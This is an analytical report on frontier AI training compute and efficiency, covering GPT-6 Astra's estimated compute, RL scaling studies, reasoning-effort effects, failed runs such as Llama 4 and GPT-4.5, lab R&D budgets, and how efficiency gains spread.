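OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without publishing a compute figure. According to 72news.ru's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra и объявила эру сильного ИИ*, a Russian news report based on Axios, OpenAI trained it on its largest cluster yet, with more than 100,000 chips in Texas. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) adds that training took 90 to 120 days and estimates the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, assuming $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour.

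These details allow a better estimate than OpenAI's total stock of chips does. If the chips were NVIDIA GB200s running at 40 percent utilisation, 90 days would give

100,000 × (7.8 × 10^6) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP

and 120 days would give about 1.0 × 10^27. GPT-4.5 probably took between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10^26, so Epoch AI's prediction seems to have been right. It isn't certain, because neither report gives the type of chip, and with older H100s the total would be only 3 to 4 × 10^26. Low utilisation during reinforcement learning would also reduce it. With GB200s, a 90-day run would fall within GPT-4.5's range if utilisation averaged less than about 29 percent.

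The reasoning behind the prediction is harder to check. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning but doesn't say how they compare. Josh You had expected no pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. He was wrong only if the highest estimate of Astra's training compute is right and nearly all of that compute went to pretraining.

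### Equal reinforcement learning, unequal results

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, did the largest public study of how reinforcement learning responds to more compute. They used over 400,000 hours on GB200 chips, mainly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They measured the pass rate, the average share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and fitted the curve

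R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R_0 the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point.

The longest run took 100,000 chip-hours. The curve fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, predicted a perfect score when fitted to the same data.

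The researchers compared their own recipe, ScaleRL, with recipes published by other developers, including DeepSeek, Mistral and MiniMax. The recipes levelled off at different pass rates, and ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 0.61 in this comparison. They also changed one part of the recipe at a time and found that some choices mainly affect the ceiling and others mainly the speed:

| Mainly the ceiling | Mainly the speed |
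|---|---|
| The loss function, which turns rewards into updates | How the chips divide generation and training |
| 32-bit precision in the model's last layer (0.52 to 0.61) | How the loss averages over tokens and answers |
| More answers per update | How the weights of the answers are scaled |
| Longer reasoning during training | The selection of problems as training goes on |
| A larger model | |

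A difference in speed works like an ordinary compute multiplier. If two recipes have the same A and B but one has half the C_mid, that one needs half the compute to reach any given pass rate. A difference in ceiling can't be expressed as a multiplier. Suppose two recipes both start at a pass rate of 0.30, with C_mid at 2,000 chip-hours and B at 1, but have ceilings of 0.61 and 0.52. After 16,000 chip-hours, they reach 0.58 and 0.50. No amount of extra compute will get the weaker recipe to 0.58, because its ceiling is 0.52.

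Small experiments can also favour the wrong recipe. Runs with small batches did better at first but levelled off sooner, and runs with a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer improved more slowly at first than runs with a limit of 14,000 but ended higher. A lab that can't afford long test runs might therefore choose a method with a low ceiling, although Khatri and colleagues' curves are meant to show this early.

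Any one choice matters less than the table suggests, because the benefits overlap, as they do with changes to pretraining. When the researchers started from the complete ScaleRL recipe and undid one choice at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed only in how fast they got there. The 32-bit last layer, worth 9 percentage points in the simpler recipe, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the complete one, though it did help Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model.

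The gains from reinforcement learning depend heavily on the base model. Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, even though it had done badly for its size at predicting Wikipedia text in Taylor and McCoy's benchmark. So loss on that kind of text may be a poor guide to how well a model responds to reinforcement learning.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that even the same training recipe can have opposite effects on different models. They trained Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A method's success on one lab's base model is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on another lab's.

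All these experiments are small by frontier standards. Even at 40 percent utilisation, which is high for reinforcement learning, 100,000 hours on GB200s give only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Grok 4's reinforcement learning

xAI said at the launch of Grok 4 that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If so, reinforcement learning took half of the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates for the model, or about 1,200 times the chip-hours DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. According to Khatri and colleagues, xAI used more than ten times as much compute for this stage as it had for Grok 3. xAI also suggested that the two models had equal pretraining, which would mean that reinforcement learning for Grok 3 used less than about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining.

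Grok 4 scored 8.7 points higher than Grok 3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at a time when the best score was rising by perhaps 6 points over five months. The extra reinforcement learning helped, but GPT-5 and Alibaba's far smaller Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking reached similar scores, probably with less compute.

xAI's recipe may have had a low ceiling or too few good tasks. Or Grok 4 may already have been near the flat end of its curve, where even a good recipe gains little from more compute. To tell which, we would need xAI's unpublished training curves and the amount of compute OpenAI and Alibaba used for the same stage. Using equal compute also doesn't show which split is best, since most of the benefit might have come from the first tenth of it.

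### The same weights at different efforts

A model's score can still change after training has fixed its weights, because a user or tester can let it reason for longer, make several attempts or use tools such as a code interpreter. These methods use more compute when the model is run but don't add to its training compute.

In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a Qwen model, after training on mathematics, solved 9.9 percent of the problems in BoxNet, a planning task, with one attempt at each. With 1,024 attempts at each, it found a correct solution to 51.0 percent. Someone who didn't know the number of attempts would think the scores came from two very different models.

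Commercial models have a setting for reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index at maximum effort, but the model's default is medium. At maximum effort, it took an average of 19.2 minutes and cost $6.24 per task, compared with a median time of 13.1 minutes for comparable models. A customer using the default gets the same weights but may not get the performance that score reflects.

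The tools and software around a model can matter as much. OpenAI advertises a score of 99.9 percent for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, got the same score with software that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, but 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software.

The same product name can cover different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a single system that automatically switches between answering quickly and thinking for longer, plus a Pro version that reasons more. Readers can't tell from a table that lists only "GPT-5" how much the model reasoned.

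To compare labs fairly, evaluators should give every model the same tools, software, number of attempts and time limit. They should test each model at several effort settings and publish the cost per task next to each score. Two labs' "high" settings can differ greatly in cost, so evaluators should compare scores at the same cost. Computation per answer would be a better measure than cost for studying training efficiency, because prices include the lab's profit margin, but outsiders can rarely calculate it for closed models.

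Comparing models with reasoning turned off is closer to comparing base models, but it penalises a lab that devoted most of its post-training to reasoning. Comparing them at maximum effort favours the lab willing to spend more per answer. If one lab leads at every cost, including the lowest, greater effort can't explain its lead. If the lead changes with cost, which lab has the better model depends on the budget.

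### Does post-training add capability or draw it out?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes post-training as a set of techniques "to elicit the latent capabilities" of a pretrained model. He writes that GPT-4 could already reason in steps to some extent, which led OpenAI to train models specifically to do it. On this view, pretraining limits what post-training can achieve, so a lab can't make up for a poor base model afterwards.

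Yue and colleagues provide the best-known evidence for this. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Post-trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its post-trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

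For example, suppose the base model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and a harder one 1 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 15.5 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model averages 96 percent and the trained model only 50 percent, because the trained model no longer produces the rare solution to the harder problem.

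Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one test. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Distillation, by contrast, expanded the range of problems a model could solve, since the student can learn methods from a stronger teacher.

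Most evidence that training adds capability comes from tasks on which base models rarely succeed. On BoxNet, training raised the success rate of Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt, and from 34.0 to 51.0 percent with 1,024. The second figure would hardly have risen if training had only made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve within 1,024 attempts. Khatri and colleagues also cite ProRL, an earlier study in which long training led a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solution methods that the base model hadn't shown.

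Cheng and colleagues also classified the methods in 3,840 of the trained model's answers to 240 questions. Of these answers, 12.7 percent used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. For one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, whereas 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. The base model may still use some of the methods missing from its answers, because a method it uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of being absent from 16 answers. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

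Even the BoxNet result doesn't prove that training created new methods. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, reinforcement learning only changes how often a language model chooses each of its existing strategies, but the share of problems it solves when given many attempts can still rise or fall. It rises when training favours a valid strategy that was very rare. In their experiments, this share fell on most tasks, especially in mathematics, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' results.

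At the scale of published experiments, reinforcement learning seems mainly to make a model better at choosing among methods it already has. If training raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 1 to 60 percent, the base model would need about 91 attempts to have the same chance of producing a right answer, and someone would have to recognise it. On a benchmark that allows one attempt, a lab that does this training well has a better model than a rival with an equally good base model.

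The result may not hold for frontier models. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that more compute and longer interaction with an environment could produce new abilities. xAI's reinforcement learning for Grok 4 was hundreds of times larger than Khatri and colleagues' longest run. No lab has published a comparison of a frontier model with its base model over hundreds of attempts.

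## What do failed runs and experiment budgets explain?

A lab with good data, model design and post-training methods can still end up with a weak model, because a large run lasts for months and many things can go wrong in it. Labs also differ in how much compute they use to look for a good method before the final run. A model's training compute doesn't reflect the problems in its run or the amount of experimentation that came before it. At the three companies for which Epoch AI has estimates, final training runs took only 10 to 23 percent of the compute budget for research and development. Outsiders rarely see the worst results, because labs can withhold weak models.

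### How a large run goes wrong

During pretraining, thousands of chips each process part of a batch. None can move on until all have exchanged their results, so one broken chip can stop the whole run. The developer then restarts the run from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters.

In its 2024 technical report on Llama 3, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, over 54 days of pretraining the 405-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 H100 chips. It attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours, although that works out to only one interruption per chip in nearly six years. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour.

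Meta still kept the run productive more than 90 percent of the time, and its staff had to make major manual interventions only three times. Breakdowns like these make a run slower and more expensive, but they don't make the model worse for a given number of useful operations. The exception is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error and that result is used in training.

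Loss spikes threaten the model more directly. The loss jumps in the middle of a run, and sometimes it doesn't come back down. Google had about 20 spikes while training the largest version of PaLM in 2022. Each time, its engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches. When they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, there was no spike, so the text alone didn't cause the spikes. Later runs seem to have been more stable. Meta reported few spikes for Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint for V3.

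The mistakes that waste the most compute are probably methods that do well in small tests and badly in the final run. A filter that picks the best text for a short run may leave too little text for a long one. A new attention design may achieve a low loss on short passages but fail on long chains of reasoning, which the lab may not test until late. By the time such a problem appears, the lab has used most of its compute and gained less capability from it than it should have. Of all these faults, a bad method has the clearest effect on how much capability a lab gets per FLOP.

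### OpenAI's account of training GPT-4.5

In April 2025, OpenAI released a video in which staff discussed the training of GPT-4.5. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes with quotations from the video, the project took about two years and involved hundreds of people. The team began planning a year before the run and did test runs to reduce the risk. They still started the run with many unresolved problems, because fixing them all first would have taken too long. Hardware failures were frequent at first, as is usual with a new generation of chips, but later became much rarer.

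The run also needed more chips than OpenAI had in any one cluster, so the team had to train across several, which its software for GPT-4 didn't support.

One software fault crashed the run occasionally, perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand steps, and went unexplained for some time. The run also had several other symptoms that seemed unrelated. When the engineers voted on the likely cause, the right answer got the fewest votes. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a software company's summary of the same video, identifies the cause as a fault in torch.sum, the summing function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The fault was in code that most users never reach, and fixing it removed all the symptoms at once.

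Some changes the team made during the run helped more than expected. Staff also said OpenAI's best models were now limited by data rather than compute. If so, some of GPT-4.5's extra compute was spent on text that taught the model relatively little, which would have happened even in a run without faults.

Faults in the run could help explain why GPT-4.5's loss on OpenAI's code was somewhat higher than its compute would suggest, but OpenAI hasn't said how much the faults affected the loss or how much compute they wasted. Its account does show that a run with serious faults can still produce the company's best base model up to that point.

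### Llama 4

Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case of a large developer getting less than it had hoped for. In April 2025, the company released two models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. All three are mixture-of-experts models. Meta published enough figures to apply the 6ND rule:

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
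|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | about 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | over 30 trillion | at least 5.2 × 10^25 |

Meta also reported 5.0 million H100-hours for Scout and 2.4 million for Maverick. These hours imply utilisation rates of 23 and 26 percent, which are low but plausible, so the compute figures for the two released models are reliable. The compute figure for Behemoth assumes that Meta trained it on the full 30 trillion tokens.

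On Meta's own tests, Llama 4 looked more compute-efficient than Llama 3.1. Maverick's base model scored 62.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, while Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 17 times as much compute, scored 61.6. Scout scored 58.2, although Meta trained it with almost twice Maverick's compute. Maverick has nearly four times as many total parameters as Scout, and Meta also used Behemoth to train it. If Behemoth's compute is included, Maverick's total is about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Llama 3.1 405B's.

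Independent results were much worse. On Aider's multi-language programming test, Maverick solved about 16 percent of the problems. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 55 percent, with only about 1.5 times Maverick's pretraining compute. On Wikipedia text, Scout had a higher perplexity than Meta's own 3-billion-parameter model.

Meta had also advertised second place on LMArena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. An experimental version of the model, tuned for conversation, had earned that ranking, and the public version later ranked 32nd.

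Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, publicly denied a rumour that the company had trained on test questions. He blamed the new models' uneven quality on the software other companies used to run them, which he said would take time to get right. That may explain some of the early complaints, but it doesn't explain why Meta didn't release Behemoth. Meta had claimed that this model beat GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several science and mathematics tests.

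The other explanations come mostly from unnamed sources. In May 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve the Behemoth model and that some staff doubted it was good enough to release. The planned release had moved from April to June, then to the autumn or later. In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because of poor results in internal tests, and that the leaders of its new superintelligence lab had discussed abandoning it.

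SemiAnalysis offered technical reasons that month, also without named sources. It wrote that Behemoth's attention worked in separate chunks of text, so the model lost track of reasoning that ran from one chunk into the next. It also wrote that Meta had changed how the model assigned tokens to experts partway through the run, and had switched to text from its own web crawler before it could clean such data well at that scale. Meta hasn't confirmed any of this.

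The main named critic, Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He worked in a separate research group, and his remarks are about how Meta presented the models and don't explain why they were weak.

The compute figures, the poor results in independent tests and the decision not to release Behemoth are well established, but the cause of Llama 4's problems is not. If SemiAnalysis is right, Meta had ample compute, and the main problem was methods it hadn't tested well enough. Meta did better with Muse Spark a year later, so its difficulties with Llama 4 weren't permanent.

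### Did OpenAI go without a successful run?

In a much-repeated claim from November 2025, SemiAnalysis's Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that OpenAI's last successful full-scale pretraining run for a "broadly deployed" frontier model was for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Their article is about Google's chips, and they use the claim to draw a contrast with Gemini 3, which Google trained entirely on those chips. The passage gives no evidence for the claim.

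GPT-4.5 is the obvious counterexample. OpenAI finished the run and released the model in February 2025. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) calls it the company's largest and most knowledgeable model yet. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that it was proof that scaling could continue. The losses OpenAI published in 2026 partly support his claim, because GPT-4.5 predicts OpenAI's code better than GPT-4o does.

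GPT-4.5 did badly as a product. OpenAI released it only as a research preview, at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and said it might not offer it to developers in the long term (Fortune, 2025). The first version of the system card described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model", but OpenAI deleted that line within hours. It withdrew the model from its developer service that July. The claim by Patel and colleagues is therefore defensible only because it includes the words "broadly deployed" and "frontier", and it would be false without them.

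*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses on OpenAI's chart, leaving out the company's internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to the 0.76 of the model behind OpenAI's mathematical results would have taken six and a half years at the old rate, but takes eleven months at the new one. So apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI released no base model between mid-2024 and early 2026 that was much better than GPT-4o's, at least at predicting this code.

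That could be because large runs failed or because OpenAI didn't attempt them. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on LessWrong, argues that they failed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's view, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and quickly caught up. But gw calls the failure common knowledge and links to another SemiAnalysis article for it, so the comment isn't independent confirmation.

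There is also an economic explanation. According to *The Open Road* (2025), the OpenAI researcher Łukasz Kaiser said in an interview that larger pretraining runs still improved models, but that ChatGPT's success had tied up OpenAI's chips in serving customers, so the company turned to smaller models that could do the same work. This is a weak source, because *The Open Road* is an anonymous blog's copy of a social-media post summarising the interview, but the claim fits Epoch AI's account of why OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

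The two explanations predict different amounts of compute. OpenAI used a lot of it for little improvement in loss if large runs failed, but used little if it chose to train smaller models. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes about language models, reads the chart as evidence that pretraining hasn't reached a plateau, but remarks that it would be more useful with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. OpenAI hasn't published those figures, and they could settle the question only if they included unreleased models. A series of failed runs is possible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

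### Weak models that outsiders never see

Meta trained Behemoth with at least 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the result was disappointing. Meta never released the model, so it has no score on public leaderboards. If labs tend to hold back weak models, released models will vary less in capability than the full set of training runs.

A small invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose ten runs use the same training compute but have these compute multipliers, relative to a standard method:

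0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3

Labs release a model only if its multiplier is at least 1.

| | All ten runs | The six released models |
|---|---|---|
| Median multiplier | 1 | 1.75 |
| Best divided by worst | 15 | 3 |

An outsider who studies the released models would conclude that labs differ by at most a factor of 3 at this level of compute, when the true range is a factor of 15. A forecaster would also expect too much of the next run, because four in ten runs in this example turn out worse than any released model.

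Selection can also make a rich lab look more efficient than it is. In the same example, a single run has a 30 percent chance of a multiplier of 2 or more. A lab with the budget for three independent runs raises that chance to 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66 percent, if it releases the best one. Its model would have the same listed training compute as a model from a lab with the budget for only one run, although the first lab used three times as much compute in total.

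Labs don't withhold every disappointing model. Meta released Scout and Maverick, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 despite doubts about its value. Labs can also improve a weak base model with more training or use it as a teacher for other models, as Meta did with Behemoth, so the compute isn't always wasted.

A lab may hold back a successfully trained model because it is too expensive to serve, it raises safety concerns, or a better model is almost ready. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, but it would be wrong to count that model as a failed run without evidence of why Google shelved it.

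### The compute spent before the final run

Failed runs are one part of a much larger budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they went public. The money not spent on final training runs pays for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never release. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published shares.

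| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock-exchange filings. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting the training compute of each company's released models to dollars, assuming $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pretraining. They matched each period of spending with models released a quarter later, since a lab pays for a run before the model comes out.

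MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, with a range of 6.4 to 23.5. That figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research for Hailuo.

The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs must account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

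Z.ai and MiniMax spent similar amounts on final runs, but Z.ai spent about 1.7 times as much as MiniMax on everything else, and OpenAI spent 24 times as much as Z.ai. Comparing two models by their training compute leaves out these differences.

A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what works from published papers or train on the outputs of better models. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, as does Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, because it is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to settle the matter.

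### How much does an experiment budget buy?

Many individual innovations took very little compute to develop. In Barnett's study of 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Nine of the 36 took negligible compute, mostly because they compute the same result faster and so can be tested without a full training run. Some of these still need many chips at once, but only briefly.

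These low figures do not contradict OpenAI's $4.5 billion, because Barnett's totals leave out failed ideas, early exploration and most of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large run. They also exclude everything that closed labs invented and kept secret. A lab that wants to use a published idea still has to find out whether it works with its own data, design and scale.

Among innovations that took a non-negligible amount of compute, the compute used per innovation also grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If this continues, the median such innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, nearly a third of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Part of the rise may be because researchers had more chips available. Barnett expects they would run smaller experiments if compute were scarce.

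Another invented example shows how unequal experiment budgets could lead to unequal models. Two labs each do a final run of 10^26 FLOP. One has nine times that amount for experiments and the other has three times, roughly the ratios for OpenAI and MiniMax. Each test uses one percent of the final run's compute, and one idea in 50 reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1.

The first lab can run 900 tests and finds 18 useful ideas, while the second runs 300 and finds 6. If the savings multiply, the labs have compute multipliers of 1.1^18 ≈ 5.6 and 1.1^6 ≈ 1.8, so the richer lab gets about three times as much effective compute from the same final run. The real gap should be smaller, because improvements overlap, the best ideas tend to come first and the poorer lab can copy some of them, though it could be larger if some ideas only show their value in tests that the poorer lab can't run.

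### How labs organise their training teams

A large experiment budget helps only if the results reach the people who decide on the final run. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an Interconnects article by Nathan Lambert, describes how results can fail to reach them. Lambert worked on the open post-training project Tülu 3 at the research institute Ai2. His advice draws on his own work and on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs, so outsiders can't check most of it.

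Pretraining teams do only a few large runs a year, and every improvement has to be ready in time for one of them. A small group makes the final choices about data and model design, and Lambert thinks this group can't grow much. A company can hire many more people to collect data or write evaluations, but the more teams it has, the greater the risk that it can't combine their good research into one good model.

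The people who train the models learn what works, so Lambert thinks they should inform leaders' decisions. Leaders sometimes impose a technical decision that the experiments don't support, or let teams force their work into the final model to get credit for it. Focusing on a single benchmark can also hold back progress in other areas. He advises managers to expect failed runs and not to overreact to them.

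Tülu 3 shows what the work looks like at a smaller scale. The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, including those from hundreds of experimental runs. At least 80 percent of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter model and took less than a day each. Only a handful used the largest model, running on 256 chips for several days.

The project kept 100 to 600 chips running for four to five months, a total of 0.3 to 2.2 million chip-hours. If one run of the largest model took five days, it used about 31,000 chip-hours, or 1 to 10 percent of the total. So even in post-training, finding the recipe took far more compute than applying it once. Lambert estimates that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

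Lambert says information flows well from the people who train the models at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and, after several reorganisations, Google. He thinks Meta was still looking for such a culture, judging by the long gaps between its releases. Second Thoughts blames dysfunction and turnover among Meta's leaders.

Both authors partly infer how well a company is organised from how good its models are, so their opinions aren't independent evidence that organisation caused the difference. A lab's record of which experimental results it had before a large run, and which it acted on, would be better evidence. For Behemoth, such a record could show whether Meta's tests missed the problems or its managers ignored them.

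## Do efficiency leads last?

A lab's lead in compute efficiency lasts until its rivals have equally good methods. If methods improve by a factor of g a year and a new one takes T years to spread, the leading lab should stay ahead by a factor of about g^T. With g = 6 and a delay of six months, that is 6^0.5, or about 2.4. Rivals have copied several big advances within months, so a single method rarely keeps a lab ahead for long. Still, labs with far less compute have remained behind the frontier. A November 2026 study of Anthropic also suggests that the company's methods are improving faster than before, while it keeps many of them secret.

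### How methods spread

The simplest way for efficiency methods to spread is publication. DeepSeek described its compressed attention and its reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, in papers, so a competitor only has to test them. DeepSeek benefits from the same openness, since most of the innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from elsewhere.

Researchers who change employers take what they know with them, including which ideas failed, which papers rarely report. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions moves from OpenAI to Mistral as an example. But people also move to the richest labs, which pay more. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

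A lab can also work out a rival's method for itself, which is easier once it knows that the method works. This happened outside language models with DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its debut, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold came close but was clearly less accurate, scoring 80.3 percent on a standard measure compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute.

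Reasoning models spread about as quickly. Several labs released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of the announcement. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o, whose compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek used the method more efficiently than OpenAI did, though R1 is still good evidence that the method spread quickly.

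Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, can pass on some of a model's abilities without revealing how the rival produced them.

### Why copying doesn't close a tenfold gap

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considers whether labs this far behind could compete by using compute more efficiently. A technique that helps both sides equally leaves the tenfold gap in compute unchanged, so it helps the poorer lab catch up only if it benefits that lab more.

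Epoch AI doubts that poorer labs invent better methods faster. A shortage of compute pushes them to try risky designs that might save a lot of compute, whereas a frontier lab loses more if a large run fails. But a richer lab can run more experiments and hire more of the best people, and some of its efficiency gains grow with the size of the run. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

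Copying a method also takes time. Even a lab that understood a new model's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy. Rich labs copy too, especially from open models. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a 10 percent rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology increased a firm's market value by 2 to 3 percent. Market value doesn't convert into compute, so the study only loosely suggests that the benefit from other firms' research is smaller than the gap.

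Distillation does favour the follower, because the leader has already paid for the teacher. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples from R1, about 4 billion tokens in all:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
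| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 has about a fifth of R1's active parameters and keeps 95 percent of R1's score on MATH, but only 69 percent on GPQA. A single benchmark can therefore make distillation look far more powerful than it is. Epoch AI thinks distillation might reduce the compute needed several-fold when measured across broader sets of tests. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with six times fewer training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case.

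Followers also can't distil a model that its developer keeps private. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Epoch AI's overall guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

### How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model once better methods have cut the compute needed by a factor of ten. Estimates of how quickly that happens differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given result was falling by a factor of about 3 a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the yearly factor at about 6, with a range of 1 to 50. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of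 advanced AI, estimated 16 to 60.

| Improvement per year | Time to make up a tenfold disadvantage | Lead from a six-month delay in copying |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 1.7 |
| 6 | 15 months | 2.4 |
| 16 | 10 months | 4.0 |
| 60 | 7 months | 7.7 |

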